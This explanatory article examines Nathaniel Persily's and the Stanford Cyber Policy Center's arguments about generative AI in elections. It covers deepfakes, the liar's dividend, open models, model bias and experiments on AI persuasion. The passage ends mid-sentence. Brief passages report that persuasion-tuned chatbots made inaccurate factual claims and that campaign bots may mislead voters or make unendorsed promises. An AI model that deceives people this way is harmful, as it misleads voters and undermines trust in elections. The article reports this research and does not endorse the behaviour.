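# Nathaniel Persily and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center on generative AI and elections

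## Who is Nathaniel Persily, and what have he and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center done on AI and elections?

Nathaniel Persily is an American legal scholar who teaches election law and the regulation of technology at Stanford Law School. In 2024 he also co-directed the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, a research center on technology and public policy. At least 64 countries, home to about 49% of the world's population, were due to hold elections that year, according to the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024). Many commentators expected fakes made with artificial intelligence to disrupt them. Persily thought that AI would strengthen everybody who takes part in an election, honest or not, and that alarm about fakes could do more damage than the fakes. He argued this in one main essay and several talks. Enough elections have now passed, including the US midterms of November 2026, to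 check his view against what happened.

### Terms

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. They learn to do this from patterns in existing data, according to *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), one of the center's two parent bodies. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI, whether or not the maker meant to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they didn't.

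*Preparing for Generative AI in the 2024 Election*, a 2023 white paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Canes-Wrone and colleagues, describes two cases from that year that show how much political uses of generative AI can differ. In Turkey, an online supporter of Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu used AI to make a deepfake video in which the presidential candidate appeared to give a campaign speech in perfect English. In the United States, the Republican National Committee used AI-generated images to illustrate a video about a dystopian future under President Biden. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues doubted that any viewer took it for current reality.

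Persily tends to use "synthetic media" and "deepfakes" interchangeably, so his counts need careful interpretation. In a December 2024 episode of Stanford Engineering's podcast, *The future of AI and democracy*, he spoke of millions of examples of "synthetic media or deepfakes" around the world that year. He did not estimate how many were meant to deceive.

A platform is a service that distributes users' content, such as Facebook, YouTube or X. An AI developer is a company that builds generative models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, both run platforms and develop models. An open model is one whose parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) anyone can download, run and modify. Persily said on the podcast that more than sixty thousand variants of open models were then available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them.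 After a developer releases an open model, neither the company nor a government has much control over how people use it.

### Persily's career

Persily earned a law degree at Stanford in 1998 and a doctorate in political science at Berkeley in 2002, and he taught at Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania before joining the Stanford faculty. His field is the law of democracy, which covers voting rights, political parties, campaign finance and the running of elections, and he coauthored a leading casebook on it. Much of his practical work has been in redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries. According to his Stanford Law School faculty profile, *Nathaniel Persily*, courts have appointed him as an expert or special master (an outsider who carries out a task for the judge) to draw congressional or legislative maps for seven states. He was also senior research director of the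 Presidential Commission on Election Administration. In 2020 he and Charles Stewart III founded the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project, which helped local officials run a safe vote during the pandemic.

That background shows in how he discusses AI. His list of its possible uses in an election includes not only propaganda but also choosing where to put polling stations and checking signatures on mail ballots.

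Persily's work on technology began with social media. Stanford FSI's *Nathaniel Persily* lists him as co-director of Social Science One, a project to give researchers around the world privacy-protected Facebook data to study the platform's effect on democracy. In 2020 he and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, edited *Social Media and Democracy*, a survey of what research had established so far. In May 2022 he asked a Senate subcommittee for legislation that would open company data to researchers so they could measure how large the problems were. A journal article he co-wrote, published in December 2023, reported that people who search online to check misinformation can end up believing it more. By 2024 he was seeking similar outside access for AI, asking for ways to learn who uses AI tools in politics and how.

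### The center and the Internet Observatory

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center operated under that name from June 2019 to September 2025. Persily had led it since its launch, according to *Stanford Cyber Policy Center Becomes Joint Initiative*, Stanford Law School's announcement that it would run the center with FSI. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who studies online deception, joined him as co-director in February 2023, according to the law school's *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center*.

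The two directors oversaw several programs, each with its own staff and subjects. The Program on Platform Regulation worked on the law governing internet platforms. Hancock's Social Media Lab ran behavioral experiments on trust and deception. The Program on Democracy and the Internet, which Persily co-directed, studied how new technologies affect democratic politics, and the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies later produced the center's large survey of AI regulation. A report from one program is not evidence of Persily's own views, even where its conclusions resemble his.

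The Stanford Internet Observatory, a team of eight by 2024, was the part of the center that studied abuse of the platforms, including false claims about elections. Conservative groups had sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they colluded with the federal government to censor speech, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on the defense. The House Judiciary Committee, led by Republican Jim Jordan, had also subpoenaed documents and named students in its requests. The founding director, Alex Stamos, left that post in November 2023, and the research director, Renée DiResta, left in June 2024 after Stanford let her contract lapse. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, which broke the story, attributed the dismantling to the political pressure and reported that the lab would do no research on the 2024 election or any later one.

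Stanford denied this. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)*, the university wrote that it had not shut the Observatory down because of outside pressure, that the work continued under Hancock, and that the founding grants were about to run out. The two accounts differ on the cause and on whether "dismantled" is the right word. They largely agree that child safety work, a journal, an annual conference and teaching remained. Stanford also promised some further work on the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 election, which is different from tracking false content as it spreads.

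Most of what the center then produced on AI and elections was commentary, public discussion and legal analysis. The list of recent work on the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Publications Page* includes no count of AI fakes from the 2024 campaign, so the evidence for Persily's claim that deepfakes were numerous and had little effect has to come mainly from other sources.

### Talks and publications, 2023 to 2026

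People at the center spoke publicly about AI and elections in the autumn of 2023, some in a different tone from Persily's. In *Written Statement of Alex Stamos*, Stamos (2023) addressed a Senate forum on the subject on November 8, drawing on the Observatory's research but speaking for himself. Marietje Schaake, the center's policy director, called AI a wild card that "may well play a decisive role" in the coming year's votes, in a *Financial Times* article quoted in The Week's *How AI might influence democracy in 2024*.

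The white paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, from the same autumn, came out of a partnership between Stanford's business school and the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, which had brought experts together in late August. Its six authors presented it on November 16 at Stanford University's *AI and Democracy* (2023), an event at the business school. Despite the Stanford connection, Persily was not an author and the center had no part in the partnership. The six authors reached a conclusion similar to his, that voters' belief in mass manipulation was a greater worry than the manipulation itself, and published it two months before his first talk of the election year.

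He gave that talk in January 2024 to a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff. They were a useful audience because Congress had passed no general AI law and states had begun to write their own rules on deepfakes. His slides, *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, open with the question of how AI might affect elections and the answer "We don't really know". He went through polling on public fears, played a recording of Ashley, an automated campaign caller from the company Civox, and described how platforms had cut the teams that handled election content. For text, images, audio and video, he gave a cause for concern and a reason for caution. Under the heading "Overreaction as the Greater Danger", he warned against giving harmless fakes an audience. He ended with remedies, mostly disclosure and auditing, but questioned whether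 they would make a difference.

The Observatory contributed a month later, when DiResta, who still worked there, was one of four panelists at a February 13 briefing for House staff on foreign interference and deepfakes. The briefing began with a live deepfake demonstration. An outside advocacy group organized it, according to the Center for AI Policy's *February 2024 House Briefing on AI & Elections* (2024). The other panelists came from a security company, a research center and the campaign group Public Citizen, so the briefing did not state the Stanford center's position.

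In May, Persily joined Danielle Allen of Harvard and Alex "Sandy" Pentland of MIT for a panel that Allen's Harvard lab and an MIT group hosted. He said that "AI panic", his term for public alarm that exceeds AI's measured effect on elections, is itself a problem for democracy. On September 11 he spoke at Harvard Law School about the coming election, voting law, social media and AI, and ACS's *The 2024 Election* (2024) lists the event.

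The fullest written version, *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (Persily, 2024), appeared on September 24, 2024. It begins with surveys in which most Americans said that AI-made disinformation would decide the presidential election, and compares concerns about AI with older ones about social media. The *UCLA Journal of Law and Technology* reprinted the essay in 2025, and Stanford Law School posted it again in March 2026, but Persily wrote it before the election, so it does not assess the results.

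The essay belongs to *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection whose title recalls the 85 *Federalist Papers* that Hamilton, Madison and Jay wrote in support of the US Constitution. The idea came from conversations in early 2024 between Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and his colleagues. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024) lists four faculty co-chairs: Brynjolfsson, Pentland, Persily and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. They recruited 19 authors for 12 essays and asked each how AI has changed the world for democratic institutions and what vision and strategy they would propose. The contributors disagree and offer no common program. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, looks for places where AI will strain representative government and wants protected forums where citizens can deliberate. The economist John Cochrane holds that regulating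 AI endangers democracy more than AI does. Several authors came from the technology industry, including Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior executive there. The Digital Economy Lab produced the collection, but the Cyber Policy Center also includes it in its publications list.

*Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) is a Stanford Cyber Policy Center report by Florence G'sell, who directed the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies. It grew out of a student policy course in spring 2023, received money from the Project Liberty Institute, and reached its second edition in September 2024. In 460 pages, G'sell and a team of contributors compare how governments have approached generative AI. They contrast the American preference for encouraging companies to regulate themselves with China's direct commands, and place the European Union between the two.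 Elections take up a small part of the report, which lists disinformation from synthetic imagery alongside harms such as voice-cloning scams and biased algorithms. Persily's only credited role was commenting on the draft. He also spoke at the launch on October 28, alongside G'sell, an EU envoy, a lawyer from Anthropic and Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose AI safety bill the governor had just vetoed.

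On November 19, two weeks after the presidential election, Persily moderated a discussion with representatives of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement, *AI and Elections* (2024), presented it as settled that predictions of an "AI Election" had failed. The topics for discussion were whether AI would play a larger part in future elections and what the companies' policies on political use should be. The center neither recorded nor streamed the session.

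In late 2024, Allen's lab invited Persily back, together with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, to revisit the forecasts from May. In the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024), Sarah Hubbard of the lab reports that the panelists agreed most of the early fears had not come true, while AI was spreading through every part of campaigning. The podcast The Future of Everything, hosted by the Stanford scientist Russ Altman, released an episode with Persily on December 6. Persily said there that he had seen few deepfakes with any impact, and had more often seen politicians dismiss true material as fake. He was noticeably more concerned about open models and European law, which he and Altman discussed next.

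Persily produced less work on the subject in 2025. At some point before it closed, the center held a round table with the Paris Bar Association on AI and the future of democracy. Persily's Stanford seminar on December 4, 2025 covered election administration and what 2024 might indicate about the 2026 midterms.

The larger project of that period was a task force of the American Political Science Association (APSA), formed in the fall of 2025 to establish what the discipline knows about AI and politics. APSA (2026) lists Taeku Lee, Persily and Tucker as co-chairs. Persily and Tucker, who had worked together on *Social Media and Democracy*, edited the report. They released draft chapters in May 2026 because the topic was moving too fast to wait for the printed book, Persily explained in Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026).

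*Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (Persily and Tucker, 2026) has twelve chapters by close to 60 scholars. It covers elections along with the labor market, national security, public administration and the teaching of political science. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor of communication, contributed to the chapter on the online information ecosystem, which discusses how persuasive AI-generated political content is. Recurring concerns include the power of a few AI companies, bias in their systems, and the lack of agreed benchmarks for evaluation. The drafts predate the November midterms. Cambridge University Press first planned to publish the book in October 2026, but publication has since been delayed to 2027.

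Persily and Hancock now work from different institutions within Stanford. Hancock leads the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, the successor to the Cyber Policy Center. Its four programs cover AI and digital literacy, young people and phones, the future of social science, and the redesign of social media, and none has "elections" in its title. Persily co-directs the Stanford AI Governance Lab and, with his colleague Julian Nyarko, the Stanford Law AI Initiative, which covers research, teaching and contact with companies and policymakers. He and Tucker have an article, "AI Politics", due in *Political Quarterly* in 2027.

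## What does Persily say generative AI changes in elections?

Persily begins his *Digitalist Papers* essay by claiming that AI "amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors" to reach the goals they always had. He thinks this is true throughout society, including in elections. His first example is a foreign intelligence service that wants to interfere in another country's election but has too few people who write the language well. Generative AI lowers the cost of producing disinformation in that language. His second example is a challenger who can't afford advertisements, a jingle or a team to talk with voters online and by phone. AI can create the advertisements and jingle and talk with the voters, so the challenger can compete against a well-funded incumbent.

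In his January 2024 slides, Persily wrote that technology remains less important than larger social and political forces. He argued that polarization and distrust already run deep, and that people will believe their leaders' lies for as long as the leaders tell them. Simon and Altay (2025) came to a similar view of the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They think traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI.

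### What AI adds to social media

Persily also compared the problems that social media and AI cause for democracy. This is his table with the shorthand written out:

| Problem | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Distributes and amplifies it | Generates it |
| Manipulation | Targeted advertising, echo chambers | The same, with greater precision and at lower cost |
| Privacy | Platforms mine their users' data | Users of AI, including governments, mine data on the population |
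| Bias | Hate speech, slanted newsfeeds | Slanted output, and users who trick models past their safeguards |
| Market power | Control over information and advertising | Few large language models, though open models compete |

Fakes reach an audience through social media platforms. Persily said on Stanford Engineering's podcast that AI "turbocharges" both the benefits and the harms of social media. People can use it to run more sophisticated bots (automated accounts), and platforms can use it to find and remove them. He was also concerned that users can no longer easily tell whether they are talking with a person or a machine. He argued that people in a democracy judge a claim partly by who makes it.

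The difference between generating and distributing content also matters in court. Section 230, a US statute, protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Persily discussed it in September 2024 with Eugene Volokh, a law professor and senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the Hoover Institution (2024) transcript, Volokh argued that the statute doesn't protect AI developers, because their own software writes the answers, and he thought Persily agreed. One of his examples was Jeffery Battle, an aerospace instructor who was suing Microsoft. Its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, whom a court had sentenced to 18 years for levying war against the United States. The information about each man was accurate, but the software had added the link between them.

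Persily said on the podcast that social media had split into more platforms over the previous five years or so, which made him less worried about any one company's rules for speech. He was unsure whether AI would end up with a single dominant company, as online search did, but its developers were spending as if it would.

### Text, images, audio and video

A second table in Persily's slides covers disinformation alone, medium by medium.

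| Medium | Cause for concern | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Propagandists can flood the public with it | Production cost isn't the bottleneck, and existing countermeasures may work |
| Image | Fakes are impossible to detect | Photoshop is already good, yet US campaigns don't use it everywhere |
| Audio | Fake robocalls and recordings | Existing laws may cover them (?) |
| Video | Persuasive deepfakes | Mainstream media may act as a check (?) |

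The question marks are Persily's. His reason for images is probably the strongest, because it rests on experience. For years, campaigns could fake photographs convincingly but mostly didn't, so something other than technical difficulty must have held them back.

His caution about text fits badly with the foreign intelligence example. If the difficulty of producing text never held propagandists back, making it easier won't help them much. Both can be true if they specifically lacked fluent writing in a foreign language. The evidence on this is thin. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes unreleased documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company closely aligned with its government's interests. According to the documents, GoLaxy used online personas ahead of Taiwan's 2024 election and built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims,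 and Axios couldn't verify the documents. Even if they are genuine, Taiwan is a poor test of Persily's example, since Chinese propagandists already share a written language with voters there. An English-language operation aimed at American voters would be a better test.

### Can AI change voters' minds?

The first table's manipulation row contains two predictions, greater precision and lower cost. Early research on AI-written propaganda, including a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* that Alex Stamos co-wrote, dealt with text that people read. More recent experiments let people argue with a chatbot.

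*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* that December. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. Support for the favored candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved most. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs found an effect of more than 10 points, perhaps because voters' views on that question are less fixed. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, but the two measures are only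 loosely comparable, because someone can move three points on a support scale and still vote the same way.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* at the same time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They measured each person's agreement with a statement before and after, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it wrote.

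The same experiments count against the prediction of greater precision. The researchers gave some models personal information, such as a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also age, ideology and party. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that messages tailored to American participants were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either. That conflicts with the British result, although the British study was unusually large.

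Models were more persuasive when they gave facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to focus on information, the models shifted opinion by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. They estimated that a model combining every persuasive technique would shift opinion by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, against 16% in the average condition. So the propagandist in Persily's first example doesn't need detailed files on voters, because a model that argues at length and isn't careful about accuracy would shift opinion more.

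The evidence looks better for Persily's other prediction, lower cost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters took around 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Its advantage over the best human persuaders therefore seems to come from writing more text in less time, which anyone with access to a model can do at little expense.

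When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. To benefit, a campaign would have to reach voters shortly before they vote.

### Campaigns' use of AI in 2026

Persily has always seen persuasion as only part of AI's effect on elections. In his slides, he asks whether "AI" should mean only generative AI or every algorithm that learns from data, and whether people are obsessed with deepfakes. He listed making and targeting content as uses of AI, along with fundraising, getting supporters to vote and discouraging opponents from voting. For election offices, he added fraud detection and deciding where to put resources for mail ballots, alongside the polling places and signature checks already mentioned. Several of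 these tasks need software that sorts or predicts rather than generates content.

Political consultants seem to use AI in much this way. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 59% of consultants said they used AI at least weekly. Only 15% said generating creative content was a valuable use.

AI texting is the closest thing to Persily's "team" that talks with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes several companies that sell it. A person usually writes the first message, and a bot takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that by July. According to Deseret News (2026), it trains its models entirely on the candidate's own material, such as the campaign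 website. That may reduce errors but doesn't rule them out. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

The bots also collect information on what each voter wants, which campaigns then use to shape their messages. Persily predicted this change in discussing privacy, saying that the users of AI would gather data as well as the platforms. The vendors see this data collection as a benefit. The vendor behind Ashley, the automated caller in Persily's slides, suggested in Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* that officials could talk with their constituents in large numbers and let the answers influence policy.

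Another vendor of texting bots, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. If each conversation moved the voter by three points, the upper end of the range for Harris and Trump, the average shift across all the texts would be about 0.03 points. This is a crude estimate, since campaigns text some people more than once and those who reply may be easier or harder to persuade than the rest. But it shows why large effects in an experiment, where researchers pay people to take part, needn't mean large effects in an election, where the main difficulty is getting people to talk.

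### Who gains?

Because an election is a contest, a campaign's strength relative to its opponent matters more than its absolute strength. Saying that AI "amplifies everyone" doesn't establish how it changes relative strength. Suppose an incumbent can afford conversations with 100,000 voters and a challenger can afford 10,000. If AI multiplies both numbers by ten, the incumbent still reaches ten times as many voters. If it instead gives each of them 200,000 extra conversations, the incumbent reaches less than one and a half times as many. Persily's challenger example assumes something like the second case, but the word "amplifies" suggests the first.

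Some challengers fit his description. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running against a Republican congressman in heavily Republican West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But one long-shot campaign can't show that AI narrows the gap, and the pattern between the parties is no clearer. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* reports that a progressive fund, Higher Ground Labs, had put $50 million into campaign technology since 2017, while its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. Yet experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster. Willingness to use the tools may matter as much as money, at least while they are new.

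Hackenburg and colleagues consider both outcomes in their 2026 paper. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, or wealthy organizations could buy the best systems and use them to replace their professional persuaders. They also describe a possibility that Persily's claim about good and bad actors leaves out. Even if every campaign had equal access to the models, developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

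### Why Persily thinks AI can't be free of bias

Volokh had raised a similar concern in the September 2024 conversation. He expected people to ask AI how to vote, especially on ballot measures and in state legislative races, where few voters know the candidates. In a close election, slanted answers might decide the result, and voters might never notice the slant.

Persily said that a model without bias is "conceptually impossible" as well as technically difficult. He gave the example of asking an image model for a picture of a nurse. Early models drew a woman every time, and critics called that biased. But about 80% of nurses in the United States are women, so it is unclear what an unbiased model would draw.

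If an image generator asked for a nurse always draws a woman, each picture shows a typical nurse, but a hundred pictures include no men, although about 20 of every hundred nurses are men. If it draws women four times out of five, it matches the American workforce, but the same product operates around the world, and Persily asked whether it should adjust to every country. If it draws men and women equally often, neither sex is the default, but men appear two and a half times as often as they do in the job. Each option is fair by one standard and unfair by another, and the developer can't determine which standard to adopt by using more data or a better model. Persily noted that Google had tried to correct for bias in its Gemini model and ended up with historical figures who never existed.

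Political questions have the same difficulty. If a user asks which of two candidates is closer to being a communist, the model can refuse or give an answer that depends on its training data and later adjustments, and neither option is neutral.

Volokh accepted that some questions have no objectively unbiased answer, but thought some answers are objectively biased. He cited tests by the Future of Free Speech project at Vanderbilt University, in which some AI tools refused to write a post opposing transgender athletes' participation in women's sports but readily wrote one supporting it. Persily conceded that a model that answers questions about Harris but not about Trump is a problem, and said policy might "police the edges".

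The nurse example shows that nobody can define a perfectly neutral model, which is a narrower point than "conceptually impossible" suggests. Anyone can still make the same request about two candidates and check whether the model treats them alike. The outside auditors Persily wants would need tests of that sort.

Persily and Volokh also emphasized different remedies. Persily saw promise in letting users choose their AI's political leaning, though he expected this to be hard. Volokh put more weight on competition between companies. He rejected a legal duty of viewpoint neutrality because he thought a truly neutral model would be useless. It couldn't, for example, rank a mainstream argument for abortion rights above the argument that humanity is a cancer on the planet. He preferred that conservatives, socialists and others fund their own models. But he warned that rivals need more than a product.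 Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, went offline for a time after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, when Apple and Google removed it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it.

### Open models

Persily sees open models as the best hope of competition, and he called the choice about them "the democracy question when it comes to AI". People who dislike a model's politics can adapt an open one to their own purposes, as can researchers and companies in countries without the billions of dollars needed to build a large model from scratch. But abusers can adapt open models too. He told Volokh that the clearest harm from generative AI so far was the explosion of child sexual abuse imagery made with open image models. On the podcast, he said hostile governments, terrorists and criminals could also benefit from open models. He thought it was a mistake to treat AI like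 social media, where a government can regulate a handful of companies.

Russ Altman, the podcast's host, doubted that open models spread power that widely, since his own Stanford laboratory lacked the computers to adjust the largest ones. Persily answered that smaller and cheaper models would become available, and one result from Hackenburg and colleagues supports him. They had a small open model from Meta draft at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could copy the method, and so could a propagandist who wants to avoid a developer's safeguards, but they would need some help. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained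 on 56,283 conversations, so the open model's gain depended partly on a closed one.

Nobody has a good measure of how much social risk open models add to the risk from other models, and NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found it hard to estimate precisely. Persily still leaned toward openness. He told Volokh that society might simply have to "jump off that cliff together" because openness was the remedy for some of the problems they had been discussing.

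## Does distrust of true content do more harm than deepfakes?

Persily thinks distrust of true content does more harm than deepfakes. He argues that many deepfakes circulated in 2024, but few people saw most of them. When journalists report on an obscure fake, they give it an audience. Repeated warnings then teach people to doubt what they see and hear, even when it is real, which makes it easier for politicians to dismiss true evidence as fake. Eventually people trust only the sources that their own side trusts. In the abstract of his 2024 essay, Persily wrote that the panic over AI had "proven to be more of a democracy problem" than the imagery.

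Persily doesn't hold AI responsible for most of democracy's troubles. According to the Ash Center, at the May 2024 panel he repeated the view from his slides that the technology matters less than "sociological factors". So he could be right that distrust does more harm than deepfakes even if neither does much harm.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Persily's descriptions of how common deepfakes were vary widely. In May 2024 he called their prevalence minimal. In September he wrote of thousands connected with the US presidential election, and in December he gave a figure of millions worldwide. All three can be true if the millions include every AI-made political picture and almost nobody saw most of them. On Stanford Engineering's podcast he compared a deepfake without viewers to a tree falling in an empty forest.

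Researchers have documented far fewer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases of AI use in the year's elections worldwide that WIRED magazine had collected. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. One candidate in California had lost his voice to laryngitis, so he typed his messages and openly used a clone of his voice to read them to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

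"Cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing software or by staging a scene, were much more common. The News Literacy Project found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

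Kapoor and Narayanan think deepfakes had little effect because the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. People seek out claims that fit what they already believe, even if the fakes are unconvincing, so extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. Simon and Altay reach a similar conclusion, citing an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If professional campaigns change so few votes, a single fake probably changes fewer, although an invented scandal might move people more than an ordinary advertisement does.

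This evidence only indirectly supports Persily's claim that deepfakes had little effect. WIRED's list includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many fakes went unnoticed. A fake can also do harm even if it costs little to make. The robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary would have been just as deceptive if a voice impersonator had recorded it.

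Deepfakes can also do harm without changing votes. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) describes AI-generated sexual images of Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, during her 2022 campaign. Women who ran for office in Bangladesh in 2024 faced similar abuse. Estimates of votes changed don't include the effect of women deciding not to run because of such images.

### Press coverage and doubt

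The Biden robocall is a plausible example of Persily's second step. The call went to voters in one state, but headlines about it spread far beyond that state. Nobody seems to have measured how many people first encounter a fake through the news, or how many of them then believe it.

Journalists also correct fakes, as Persily acknowledged in his slides. Some experts Jackson and Conroy consulted expected national media to quickly debunk any fake of a presidential candidate. They worried more about local races, because so many local newspapers have closed. If a fake is already spreading among voters in a small district and a reporter ignores it, those voters may not learn that it is fake.

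Alarm may also have done some good. PolitiFact noted in December 2024 that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and that a federal agency had given election officials a toolkit for communicating with voters. Such precautions may have deterred some people from making fakes or helped voters recognize them. The alarm may therefore have contributed to the quiet outcome that Persily cites as evidence against it, so the outcome alone can't show whether the alarm was justified.

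On the podcast, Altman asked Persily whether skepticism might be healthy if it made people pause and think. Persily answered that most of the information people see in daily life isn't false, and that the more of it they doubt, the harder it is to make decisions about politics or anything else. He said general skepticism also makes lying easier and sends Democrats and Republicans back to separate sources.

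Danielle Allen had given nearly the opposite advice when she and Persily shared the panel in May. She thought people can now produce misinformation much faster than fact checkers can deal with it. She recommended that voters identify trusted sources early and guard against deepfakes by presuming that media is fictitious. She also wanted more education in digital skills.

Suppose that 2 of every 100 political clips a voter sees are fake. She would be wrong twice if she believed them all and 98 times if she disbelieved them all, so Persily's rule is better on those numbers. But Allen's advice begins with finding trusted sources, so a voter who follows it would doubt a clip only until a source she trusts confirms it. That works if the source is reliable, but it doesn't address Persily's concern that the two parties will choose different sources. A voter who presumes that a clip is fake also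 has a ready excuse to ignore it if it embarrasses her own candidate.

The claim that warnings spread doubt rests more on expert opinion than on measurement. Declining public confidence in news, media and institutions was the concern that drew the broadest agreement in Jackson and Conroy's research, which included interviews, a survey and a forum in January 2024. Simon and Altay warn that alarmist talk about AI could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. One expert in NPR's December 2024 review of the year's elections thought the information ecosystem had become so polluted that "people just started to give up". None of these informed judgments separates the effect of AI, or of warnings about it, from the older decline in trust.

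### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. The American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term. They suggested that as deepfakes spread and become more realistic, the public will more readily believe false claims that real evidence is fake. A politician caught on tape can keep his supporters by raising enough doubt about the tape, without proving that it is a deepfake.

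Politicians used the tactic before generative AI was widely available. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that the recordings were authentic.

Donald Trump provided the best-known example of the 2024 campaign when he wrote in August that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of a large crowd at her plane and that nobody had been there. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own pictures. A viral post argued that the photograph must be fake because the side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. Jackson and Conroy point out that this differs from the usual liar's dividend because Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame for something he had done.

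The case shows that a politician can make such a claim, but not that it worked. The best evidence on whether such claims work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments conducted between 2020 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians from both parties, mostly offensive remarks. In all five experiments some people read about the scandal (11,820 participants), and in two of them others watched it on video (3,467). Some participants then saw a statement in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. In one version, the politician said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and tried to rally supporters. For comparison, other participants saw an apology, a simple denial or no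 response.

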